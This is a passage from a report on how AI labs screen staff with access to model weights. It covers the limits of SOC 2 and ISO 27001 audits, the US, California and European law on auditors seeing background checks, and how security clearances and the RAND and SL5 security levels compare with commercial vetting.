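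Audits can also miss background checks on staff who joined before the audit period. CDCK's auditor sampled current employees to see whether they had signed a confidentiality statement that year, but sampled only new hires for background checks. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019, so a similar background-check test in 2022, when he began copying files, could not have included him. A customer who collects a company's reports for every year can cover more of the staff, though not those hired before the first audit. Audit periods can also be short. OneMeta's report covers only August to October 2024, and a small company may hire very few people in three months.

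### ISO 27001 and "proportional" screening

ISO 27001 comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. A company that wants a certificate pays a certification body to audit how it manages information security. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

The company first assesses its risks and decides which controls it needs. It then compares them with a reference list in the standard, where control 6.1 is staff screening. In a statement of applicability, it records whether it has included each control on the list, why or why not, and whether it has put the control into practice, according to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022*. A company can therefore leave out screening if it can justify this to the certification body, although an AI lab would find that hard.

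On paper, control 6.1 requires more than the SOC 2 criteria do. It calls for background checks on all candidates before they join and "on an ongoing basis" afterwards, as quoted in O'Reilly's *People Controls (ISO/IEC 27001, A.6)*. But the checks must take account of local law and be "proportional to the business requirements", the sensitivity of the information and the perceived risks. The company judges this itself. The handbook's examples of possible checks are identity, CV, qualifications and character references, but not a criminal-record search. Unlike the rules for the US electricity grid, control 6.1 sets no fixed minimum.

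This freedom is reasonable, because an international standard that demanded criminal-record checks would be impossible to follow in places where employers may not lawfully carry them out. The word "proportional" can also work against a lax company. Hicomply's *ISO 27001 Annex A 6.1*, a guide from a firm that sells compliance software, contrasts a customer-support agent, who may need little screening, with a system administrator, who may need extensive checks. Auditors expect the company to justify the difference. A lab that calls its model weights its most valuable asset would struggle to justify giving the people who administer them the same check as a receptionist.

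Outsiders usually can't see that justification, because the certificate lists only the company's name, the standard and the part of the business it covers. The justification is in the statement of applicability and the audit report, and the company decides who sees those documents.

### How suppliers drop out of the report

CDCK runs its service on space and servers rented from Hurricane Electric, Equinix and Amazon Web Services. Its auditor did not examine any of these suppliers, which is called carving them out. The audited company lists what it expects a carved-out supplier to do, and the auditor's opinion holds only if the supplier does it. The alternative is the inclusive method, in which the auditor also examines the supplier's relevant controls, with the supplier's cooperation.

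The two items on CDCK's list are that Amazon should manage access to the software underneath the cloud service, and that all three suppliers should restrict entry to their buildings and equipment to "authorized personnel". Neither item requires the suppliers to have screened those people. METR also carves out Amazon, and expects it to keep its data centres physically secure and handle the destruction of equipment, but METR's list doesn't include screening either.

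The reader must therefore ask for the supplier's own report. METR says it reviews Amazon's SOC 2 report at least once a year. That report may in turn carve out a landlord or a security firm. An AI lab's carved-out suppliers could include the company whose technicians open the servers that hold the model weights, and the lab's own report could be clean without covering any of those technicians.

An audit can leave out workers from staffing agencies without any notice to the reader. The auditor samples from a personnel list that may not include them, since the agency employs them. The lab may also not list the agency as a carved-out supplier, because the agency provides people rather than a hosting service.

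### Which developers hold reports, and who can read them

OpenAI and Anthropic cite both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and xAI cites SOC 2, but none of the three says in its safety documents what the auditors tested about staff screening. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell cloud services, and their audit reports on those services need not cover the teams that train their AI models.

At any lab, a SOC 2 examination may leave out the computers on which researchers train new models. The AICPA explains that the examination measures controls against a company's commitments to its customers, and an AI lab's customers mainly want to know that their own data are safe. A lab could therefore reasonably have only its chatbot and paid service examined. METR's report similarly covers the platform on which it runs its evaluations but excludes "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts". At a lab, the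 excluded part might hold the unreleased weights. Checks on new employees are often company-wide, so the auditor's test of screening might still include researchers, but a reader would have to see the full report to find out.

Few outsiders can read a SOC 2 report. Schellman restricts the use of CDCK's report to the company, its customers and prospective customers, business partners, their auditors, and regulators who understand the subject. No one else may rely on it. A prospective customer normally has to sign a confidentiality agreement first, and so could not publish the report's contents. A company can still publish its own report. CDCK's is on the internet although its cover is marked "Proprietary & Confidential", and METR has published its report too.

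| Document | Who can normally read it | What it can prove about screening |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Customers and partners, usually in confidence | The company had a screening control on a given date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Customers and partners, usually in confidence | The company had completed checks for a sample of new hires |
| SOC 3 report | Anyone, if the company publishes it | The auditor was satisfied overall; no result for screening |
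| ISO 27001 certificate | Anyone who asks, in most cases | A certification body approved the company's security management |
| ISO 27001 statement of applicability | Whoever the company chooses | Whether the company includes screening, and why |

### How good are the auditors?

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for security audits, of faking this work for hundreds of customers. According to Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review. The writer also alleged that two audit firms simply approved the results. Delve replied that it gives customers templates and only collects information for independent,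 licensed auditors, who issue the reports. The allegations are unproven. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary for companies that rely on such reports, says there is no way to tell how widespread such practices are.

DeepDelver reports that 99.8 per cent of the SOC 2 reports in a leaked set had identical text, down to the grammatical mistakes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because honest reports also share a lot of text. METR and CDCK used different auditors, yet the sentence "Background checks are performed for employees as part of the hiring process" in METR's report is nearly identical to one in CDCK's. The more serious allegation is that the conclusions were written before the review. If so, "No exceptions noted" beside a background-check test would prove nothing about screening, because nobody had looked at a file before writing it.

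Complaints about cheap, fast reports go well beyond Delve. Zeltser writes that auditors who work quickly and keep clients happy win repeat business at the expense of rigour. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release, claims that the SOC 2 market is repeating the mistakes that destroyed Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* links the pressure to obtain SOC 2 reports with the spread of SOC 2 software and the arrival of new audit firms. RISCPoint and KPMG both compete for this business, so they gain if customers distrust cheaper rivals. Zeltser's point about incentives is still sound, and it applies to expensive firms too, since the audited company also pays them. Microsoft's arrangement with Kratos, which assessed the company's government cloud, drew the same criticism.

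The accounting profession has responded mainly by checking its members more closely. US audit firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of their work. According to Zeltser, the AICPA has catalogued common faults in SOC examinations and now requires peer reviewers to look at them. Its standards board also proposed changes to the general rules for this kind of work in February and March 2026 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026).

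The SOC 2 criteria are changing as well. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA wants to reorganise them and add points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts and poisoned training data. None of the additions that Umesh lists concerns staff vetting. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027. A separate proposal would update the criteria for the description in which a company sets the boundary of the system under examination (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

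Stricter peer review should make it more likely that an auditor opened the 25 files. It won't make the files more informative, because the company still writes the control that the auditor tests. A lab could change this without waiting for new criteria by writing a control that requires everyone, including agency staff, to complete a listed set of checks before getting access to model weights and to repeat them every two years. The auditor would then have to test that control instead of the usual one, and the report would list any exceptions.

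## Can an auditor lawfully see employees' background-check results?

An accountant testing screening for a SOC 2 report usually needs only proof that each check took place, but a reviewer judging the quality of the checks has to read what they found. A San Francisco lab can, with little legal risk, give her dates and totals for the checks on staff with access to model weights, and she can read the full report on any employee who gives clear written permission. Without that permission, her best argument for reading a report is that she works for the lab, which makes her less independent.

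The access that AI labs have recently given outside assessors doesn't show whether an auditor can lawfully see background-check results. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four research groups would study its models inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with researchers. The list doesn't include personnel files, which is reasonable because the groups are assessing how models behave. Critics say this access falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. But ordinary employees can't read their colleagues' background checks either, so even keeping that promise in full would not have given the groups those files.

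### Who may receive a report

The FCRA lets a screening vendor supply a report only for the purposes listed in 15 U.S.C. § 1681b. A lab qualifies because it has an "employment purpose", which means evaluating someone for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention. Auditing an employer is not a listed purpose.

The list includes a "legitimate business need", but *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), by Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff, interprets this narrowly. It applies the term to transactions that people start for personal, family or household reasons, such as renting a flat. It also says that a journalist can't obtain a report to prepare an article. These staff opinions don't bind courts, and rule-making power over most of the act passed to the CFPB in 2011, but they remain a detailed guide to the text.

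The reviewer might argue that her work is an employment purpose. FTC staff interpreted that term liberally in a letter that cites *Hoke v. Retail Credit Corporation*, in which a federal appeals court considered a report sent to the Texas medical board to help it assess a physician's application. A reviewer with the power to bar a named engineer from the model weights would be in a similar position, whereas one who grades the lab's vetting is evaluating the lab rather than the engineer. Neither section 1681b nor the staff's interpretations mention such a reviewer, so they don't settle the question.

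An auditor can't avoid the problem by getting the reports from the lab instead of the vendor, because the act forbids any person to "use or obtain" a report except for a listed purpose that a user has certified to the vendor. An auditor who reads a report on the lab's screen and takes no copy might deny having obtained it, but would find it harder to deny having used it. A wilful violation can cost $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of harm, plus punitive damages.

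### Working as the lab's agent

According to FTC staff, an agent may obtain a report for a client who has a permissible purpose, as long as the agent obtains it for that purpose. For example, a detective agency may obtain a report when investigating a client's prospective employee. A lab may use reports to evaluate its current staff for retention or reassignment, so it could hire the reviewer to go through all 200 files and advise whether each person should keep access to the weights. The lab would need staff to authorise reports during employment, which they can do once, at hiring, if the form makes clear that it covers later reports.

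This arrangement suits an internal audit. If the reviewer shared what she had read with a customer, a regulator or the public, she would no longer be helping the lab make decisions about its staff, and the argument for her access would weaken.

She would also have to be careful about what she wrote because, in the staff's view, a document that includes information from a background report is itself a consumer report. Anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates such information for a fee, to supply it to third parties, is a consumer reporting agency and has the same duties as a screening vendor. A single audit would probably not count as "regularly", but a firm that audited every lab each year and passed on findings about named people would risk becoming one.

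The definition excludes information that can't reasonably be linked to a person. The reviewer could therefore write that 12 of the 200 had a conviction, but she should not write that the head of storage has one, even without naming him.

### What the lab promised its vendor

Some obstacles are in the lab's contract with its vendor. The FCRA requires the lab to certify why it wants reports and that it will use them for nothing else. FTC staff tell vendors to go further and have each customer promise not to share a report with anyone except its subject or "another party having the same purpose in the same transaction".

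A lab that breaks such a promise may face a claim for breach of contract, and the vendor may stop supplying it with reports. The two companies can change the contract, for example to allow a reviewer who acts as the lab's agent or has the employee's permission, but they can't use it to permit a purpose that the statute does not list.

The exception for a party with the same purpose may help with contractors. A staffing agency and a lab are both deciding whether the same engineer should do the same job, and the staff treat independent contractors as covered by "employment purposes". The agency could plausibly let the lab read the engineer's report, though today it usually only confirms that she passed. The exception does not help the lab's auditor.

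A memo by the lab's own analyst, for example on an engineer's foreign directorships, is not a consumer report, so only privacy law would restrict who could read it.

### The employee's permission

A vendor may supply a report if the person it describes gives written instructions to do so. FTC staff would accept "I authorize you to procure a consumer report on me". They would reject a signed statement that the employee understands reports may be obtained, because it only tells her what might happen. An electronic signature can be enough. The vendor must have procedures to check that the permission is genuine, and it may still refuse, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't require it to supply reports.

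The lab should ask for this permission on a separate sheet, because a paragraph about auditors could invalidate the stand-alone disclosure it gives candidates.

An employee can also give the reviewer her own copy of the report. The FCRA does not prohibit an employer from giving her one, and California lets her request one when the lab orders the report. If she signs a power of attorney, the vendor may disclose its whole file on her to the reviewer, including archived records. The vendor must also list who obtained a report on her for employment purposes in the past two years. The reviewer could use that list to confirm, without relying on the lab, that the lab had ordered a recent check.

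### Courts and government agencies

A vendor may release a report in response to a court order, a grand jury subpoena, or a subpoena issued under either of two other federal statutes listed in section 1681b. An ordinary agency subpoena is not enough unless a judge has signed it. An agency without its own permissible purpose can generally get only identifying details from the vendor, such as a person's addresses and employers.

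A regulator would do better to ask the lab for the reports. FTC staff accept that a creditor may give consumer reports to a regulator with jurisdiction over it without becoming a consumer reporting agency, and the same reasoning should apply to an employer. An agency with legal authority to inspect labs would therefore have a stronger claim to the files than a private auditor.

### California's privacy laws

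California's background-check law, ICRAA, applies to most reports that a lab buys. The FCRA's special rules for "investigative" reports apply only when a vendor has interviewed people such as neighbours or colleagues, but Seyfarth explains that ICRAA covers information from any source. A report based only on a search of court files can therefore fall under ICRAA.

ICRAA requires the lab to tell the candidate the purpose of the background report. If the notice mentioned only hiring, an employee could reasonably object if the lab later showed the report to an auditor. It is less certain that this would breach ICRAA, because the law's list of permitted purposes restricts vendors more directly than employers. A lab that plans audits could reduce the risk by mentioning them in the notice.

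Employees must sue individually to claim ICRAA's $10,000 minimum. Under the California Civil Code, a court may award more on top of that if the violation was grossly negligent or wilful. Seyfarth says there is little case law on whether the $10,000 applies to each report or to each violation. If the lab mishandled all 200 reports, the minimum awards would total $2 million at one per employee, or $6 million if courts counted every breach separately and found three in each report.

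The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees' data since January 2023, but it largely exempts background reports as long as the company handles them as the FCRA allows. A lab that gave a report to someone with no permissible purpose could therefore breach the FCRA and lose the exemption. The exemption doesn't cover in-house memos. To share them, the lab would need to have told staff about the purpose, disclose only what the audit needs, and bind the auditor by contract.

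California's constitution also gives people a right of privacy, which the state's Supreme Court applied to private organisations in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994). An employee must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion of that privacy. The court then weighs the organisation's reasons, and the employee can argue that a less intrusive method would have worked. The lab would have a stronger defence if it told employees clearly about the audit and had the auditor read the files in a supervised room. Emailing the auditor 200 unredacted files would be difficult to defend.

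### European staff

An auditor needs her own legal ground to see the background-check results of a lab's staff in Dublin or London. The GDPR restricts the disclosure of criminal-record data as well as its collection, so a rule that lets the employer check a candidate doesn't automatically let an auditor read the result. The lab must also limit the disclosure to what the audit requires. If the auditor only wants to know whether someone was screened before getting access, the date of the check is enough, and the lab would struggle to justify showing her the certificate.

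Consent is a little more useful in an audit than in hiring, because an employee could refuse an auditor without consequences if the lab never learned of the refusal. British law accepts consent as one ground for handling criminal-record data. If employees later withdraw consent, the auditor may lose files partway through the audit.

Transferring the data to the United States adds another step, and letting an auditor in California open a file on her screen counts as a transfer. She can receive the file under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework if her firm has certified that it follows the framework's rules for personnel data. Non-profit research groups generally can't join, because the framework depends on enforcement by US agencies that have little power over them. The usual alternative is standard contract terms approved by the European Commission, along with an assessment of the risks under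 US law. A European auditor who read the files in Dublin would avoid the transfer.

### Why a lab may refuse even when the law allows it

A folder of reports on everyone who can copy a model's weights would show a spy whom to approach and what might embarrass them. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A leak from an auditor could also expose the lab to claims under California's privacy act, which allows damages of roughly $100 to $800 per person after certain breaches caused by poor security. Damages for 200 people would be at most about $160,000, so the harm to the staff and to the lab's security matters more.

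Lawyers will worry that an audit could end privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice out of court. The vendor's report is not privileged, but a lawyer's memo on whether to reject the candidate may be, and showing it to an outsider usually ends that protection. Documents prepared for litigation are more likely to stay protected. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost protection for such a document by showing it to its auditor, though some courts have decided differently. The lab can often avoid the problem by keeping legal advice separate from the record of the hiring decision.

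Staff trust is harder to protect. An employee who tells the security team that a stranger asked about her parents expects only a few people to know. If she thinks outside reviewers will read her statement, she may keep quiet next time, and the lab will lose information that no background-check vendor could have supplied.

The report may no longer exist. British guidance suggests employers should not usually keep criminal-record certificates for more than six months, although they may keep a note of the date and the recruitment decision. US federal rules require companies to destroy reports securely but set no deadline. There may never have been a document, because the vendor may have reported its findings orally, which FTC staff accept. ICRAA requires vendors to make a copy available to the employee for at least two years, so she may be able to recover a report the lab has deleted.

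### What a lab can share

The table ranks five forms of evidence from the easiest to share to the hardest.

| Form | Main condition | Coverage | Depth | Accuracy | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate figures | No group so small that it identifies someone | Share of staff screened | Only if the lab counts each kind of check | Nothing | How many findings led to a refusal or restriction |
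| Result and date for each person | Numbers in place of names | Who was screened, and whether before access | Nothing, unless the lab lists the checks | Nothing | The outcome without the reasons |
| Redacted report | No details that point to one person | Proof for each file in the sample | Which places and years the vendor searched | Little, because nobody can repeat a search without a name | Little, unless the lab attaches its decision |
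| Full file by consent | A specific signed instruction | Volunteers only | All the checks | The reviewer can compare the report with court files | The finding and the decision, if the lab recorded both |
| Full file in a supervised reading room, without consent | In the US, a reviewer acting as the lab's agent | Everyone | All the checks | The same, if she may take notes | The same, for every difficult case |

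When a lab tells an auditor about an individual's check, "completed on March 2" is safer than "passed on March 2". A company may describe its own dealings with a person without creating a consumer report, but FTC staff warn that an explanation based on outside information may be one, and "passed" is based on what the vendor found. For the same reason, the lab should be cautious about stating why someone failed.

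Redaction protects people less than it seems to. A report with the name blacked out may still show a degree from Zurich, two years at a chip company and a start date in May, and many colleagues would recognise the person from those details.

A reviewer who can't see the files can ask the lab to sign a formal statement about them. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has agreed to something similar. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Similarly, a lab could attest that all 200 people had completed a listed set of checks before getting access to the weights. It would be easier to hold the lab to this than to a sentence about "screened"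 personnel, but the reviewer would still be taking the lab's word for it.

### Why volunteers give a misleading sample

Reading full files with employees' consent looks like the best compromise, since the reviewer sees everything and no employee is exposed against their will. But people with something on their record are probably less likely to agree.

Suppose that 190 of the 200 reports are clean and 10 contain a finding, such as a conviction or an undeclared directorship. If 80 per cent of employees with clean reports consent and 20 per cent of those with findings do, the reviewer reads 152 clean reports and 2 with findings. She would conclude that about 1.3 per cent of staff had a finding, when the true figure is 5 per cent. She would also miss eight of the ten files that could show whether the lab makes sound decisions.

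The auditor can partly make up for the 46 refusals by reporting them. If all 154 files she read were in order, then between 77 and 100 per cent of the 200 are. That range is accurate but wide, and 77 per cent would be unacceptable for people who administer model weights.

An employee's refusal to share her report is weak evidence against her. She may have an old conviction that the lab already weighed, a former name she doesn't want to discuss, or a dislike of strangers reading about her. Consent isn't evidence of loyalty either, since the impostor KnowBe4 hired had a clean report and could have willingly shared it.

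The lab could make consent a condition of access to the weights. The FCRA does not prohibit an employer from acting against someone who refuses to authorise a report, although FTC staff note that it doesn't specifically authorise this. They were discussing the employer's own checks, so the law is less certain for a lab that punished someone for refusing an outside auditor. Requiring consent would give the auditor a complete sample, but the consent would no longer be voluntary and would probably be invalid under the GDPR.

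Who asks employees for consent also matters. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases choose which staff the assessors speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others. Under similar terms, a vetting reviewer would need the lab's help to find volunteers, and the lab could work out who had refused. Staff would then have a reason to consent even if they were unwilling, and the lab could leave out anyone whose file it didn't want the reviewer to see.

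## How does a security clearance differ, and could AI labs use one?

A security officer at a US defence contractor can look up in a federal database whether a visiting engineer is eligible for top-secret information. The officer doesn't see her debts, relatives or medical history, but can rely on the result because federal officials judge everyone by the same written criteria. A reviewer at an AI lab has nothing comparable for staff with access to model weights.

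A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. A private company's model weights are not normally classified, so most people at AI labs can't get a clearance, even if they are willing to be vetted.

### From sponsor to decision

People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency, or a company with a classified contract, has to sponsor them because the job requires access to classified information. Suppose a defence contractor sponsors an engineer, a US citizen, for a top-secret clearance.

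An applicant for a clearance first completes Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It asks for ten years of addresses, jobs and schools, and it asks about relatives and friends abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental-health treatment. Deliberately giving a false answer is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, whereas someone who lies to a private employer usually risks only losing the job.

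Investigators then check her answers. Federal investigations have come in five tiers, which the government is merging into three. A secret clearance requires Tier 3, which is mainly record checks. A top-secret clearance requires Tier 5, in which investigators also interview the candidate and people who know her, such as colleagues and neighbours. Some agencies add a lie-detector test, which most private employers are not allowed to use. Many federal checks have nothing to do with classified information. According to RAND, all federal employees, contractors and members of the armed forces go through some form of vetting, including for "public trust" positions.

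An adjudicator weighs the findings against the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities, and the misuse of computers. Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it, so gambling debts weigh more heavily against a candidate than hospital bills she is paying off. Candidates can read the guidelines beforehand, and *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) summarises them for applicants. None of the lab documents described earlier sets out comparable criteria.

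If the government intends to refuse her a clearance, it gives her written reasons. As a contractor's employee, she can reply, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and appeal. She is unlikely to win in the ordinary courts, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

Once she has access, continuous vetting begins. Automated systems search criminal, financial, travel and other records for new entries. The government used to wait five or ten years to reinvestigate. She must also report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, on forms like the one Benjamin Bishop falsified.

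The employer of a cleared worker also needs a clearance, called a facility clearance. Officials vet the company's senior managers and examine whether foreign owners could influence it. A company must declare any foreign shareholder with 5 per cent or more, and the Japanese group SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Foreign ownership does not rule out a clearance. The American subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems does classified work under an agreement that limits what its parent can see and control.

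| | Commercial check | Top-secret clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions allowed | Limited by employment and privacy law, especially on convictions, debt and health | Debts, drugs, mental health, relatives and contacts abroad |
| Sources | Vendors' databases, courthouses, former employers | Similar records, plus FBI and other government files and interviews |
| Who decides | The employer, by its own criteria | Federal adjudicators, by 13 published guidelines |
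| Who can confirm the result | Usually only the employer and the vendor | Security officers at agencies and cleared companies |
| Later monitoring | Whatever the employer chooses | Automated record checks and a duty to report |
| Time | Minutes to about a week | About eight months on average in late 2024 |
| Cost | Under $10 to more than $100 | More than $5,000, which the government pays |

The federal database is open only to people with a role in the clearance system, so a private auditor could not use it to check a lab. It also records only eligibility for classified information, so it would not show whether someone should administer a company's storage.

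### Why most lab staff have none

A lab without a classified contract has no basis for sponsoring anyone for a clearance. Even a lab that has one can sponsor only the people who need classified information for the work, because the rules for cleared companies forbid them to build up a reserve of cleared staff. If 30 engineers adapt a model for an intelligence agency, the lab can't also sponsor the 200 people who look after its commercial weights.

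Many of the others are ineligible because only US citizens can hold a clearance, apart from rare limited authorisations for foreigners with special skills. In the earlier example of a lab where 200 staff have access to the weights, the 120 citizens would be eligible, but the 40 permanent residents and 40 visa holders would not. Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan would have been ineligible too. A lab also can't simply require a clearance for work with its weights, because that would amount to requiring citizenship without a government requirement to do so.

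Some lab employees hold clearances. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that work in classified environments. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work, it said its own cleared engineers and safety researchers would take part. Neither company said how many of its employees hold clearances. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that agreements between the Commerce Department and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments, and any lab employee who sees classified results would need a clearance. These arrangements concern teams that serve the government, and outsiders learn nothing from them about the engineers who run the training clusters.

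The labs have also begun to hire people the government once vetted. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Their experience probably helps more than their old clearances, since the government stops monitoring people who leave cleared work and have no new sponsor.

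### How the system has failed

A private company called USIS used to conduct more background investigations for the US government than any other contractor. In January 2014 the Justice Department accused it of submitting at least 665,000 incomplete investigations as complete between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40 per cent of its total. The government paid for each completed case, and managers allegedly released files without the required quality review to meet revenue targets. The allegation was that nobody at USIS had properly checked these files for gaps before officials used them, not that 665,000 people went uninvestigated. USIS's parent company settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that it claimed the government owed it, and no court ruled on the allegations.

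USIS also reinvestigated Edward Snowden in 2011, when he was a contractor working on the National Security Agency's computer systems. According to a government review that the Wall Street Journal described in 2013, the investigators did not verify his account of his previous job at the CIA, and the only character references they interviewed were his mother and his girlfriend. Two years after the reinvestigation, he gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The House Intelligence Committee put the number he removed at 1.5 million. A thorough reinvestigation might have turned up his disputes at the CIA, but it is far from clear that it would have revealed a plan to leak. His job was similar to that of an engineer who administers model weights, since both jobs require broad access to keep the systems running.

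Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit and posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine on the chat service Discord. According to prosecutors, his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about weapons and make racial threats, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit because of those remarks. He still got a top-secret clearance in 2021. In autumn 2022 supervisors twice warned him about looking at intelligence he did not need. He kept his access until his arrest in April 2023, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of those who knew about his behavior had deliberately failed to report all they knew to security officials. Automated record checks could not have made up for this, because the relevant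 facts were in his colleagues' memories and internal memos.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has criticised the clearance system's quality and speed for years. In 2009 it estimated that 87 per cent of about 3,500 investigation reports behind recent top-secret clearances lacked required documents. It found that 98 per cent of the agencies it examined missed their deadlines for most initial clearances in 2016, up from 73 per cent in 2012. In January 2018 it put the process on its list of high-risk government programmes, partly because the government lacked adequate measures of investigation quality. In 2023 it reported that the Pentagon had spent more than half a billion dollars on a new vetting computer system that it had expected to finish in 2019 but still hadn't completed.

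Missing documents don't prove that officials cleared the wrong people, but without good quality measures, the government can't say how often they did. A reviewer who wants an error rate for clearances is therefore in much the same position as one who asks a screening vendor for its error rate.

The system also has little research behind it. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that many personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". Martin works in the field himself, at Coventry University's Protective Security Lab.

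### What RAND and the SL5 Task Force ask for

RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The report is based mainly on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom were insider-threat specialists.

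The report points out that most work with a model does not require reading the full weights. A lab could therefore give most staff a restricted interface and reserve the strictest vetting for a few. Knowledge of how to build the model is harder to confine, because many researchers need it and an engineer can leave with it memorized.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) addresses that harder problem. Its levels match those of the 2024 scale and add requirements. At level 2, a lab trains its staff in security, protects whistleblowers and follows a set procedure when people leave. At level 3, it screens people in sensitive roles, using either commercial or government services, and monitors their behaviour on company systems.

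At level 4 the lab looks much further into the private lives of its staff. They must disclose any relationship that could expose them to coercion, and they need approval for foreign travel. A security team cross-checks building-entry logs, travel, meetings and communications for unusual patterns. Staff with high-level access must take holidays, so that a colleague who fills in might notice something wrong.

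At level 5, only people cleared under a single country's system, "or an equivalent verification process", may see the most sensitive techniques. The lab does not routinely share these techniques with foreign staff, bans remote work on them, restricts travel, and may require people to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call clearances a more direct defence against a planted spy than dividing up the secrets, "though still imperfect".

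Their framework describes what a lab would probably need if it decided to resist a given attacker, and they do not recommend that every lab reach level 5. They expect the constraints to become noticeable at level 3 and to reshape how an organisation works at levels 4 and 5, where some measures might need government help and years of preparation. The researchers drew on 20 workshop participants and eight interviews. The participants disagreed most about measures that would slow research. Supporters and sceptics of strong security mostly agreed that it was needed and would be burdensome, but differed over whether protecting a particular secret was worth the disruption.

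The SL5 Task Force, a project of the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), is trying to turn level 5 into a technical standard. One of its working groups deals with personnel security, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force's draft guidance would require vetting in proportion to access for anyone allowed unescorted into the areas that hold weights. It calls vetting at the highest tiers "an active area of research" and is developing two ways to provide it.

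The first is a partnership in which the government investigates lab staff and makes the decisions, as it does for clearances. The task force considers this the strongest option but says it may need new legal authority. The second is a scheme of five "sensitivity levels" that labs could run themselves, with closer checks and monitoring at each higher level. A lab would screen people again when they moved to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raised a concern. Labs could start this without the government, though the task force says government information would help greatly. It has left open whether private vetting alone could ever be good enough for level 5.

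### NSPM-11

The government offered something like the first option in June 2026. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared intelligence about threats, joint simulated attacks and better protection for data centres. Khawam and Schnabel want labs to use this section.

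Because the memorandum uses the words "willing" and "may", a lab can decline, and an agency can set up a partnership without vetting anyone. The memorandum does not specify whom the agencies would check, against which criteria, or what they would tell the lab. It also can't give the agencies legal powers that Congress has not granted, which may matter if they want to investigate engineers who will never see classified information. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so an engineer who lost her job because of an agency's mistaken advice could not rely on it, and the appeal procedure for clearances would not obviously apply to her.

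The deadline fell on October 3, 2026. Section 4(c) does not require the agencies to announce which companies have joined, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so a vetting partnership could exist without outsiders knowing. There are signs of confidential cooperation on other matters. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. The companies themselves run the lab defences in Constantin's account of late November, and Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting. To find out whether a federal agency has checked any of a lab's staff, a reviewer would have to ask the lab.

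### The case for government vetting

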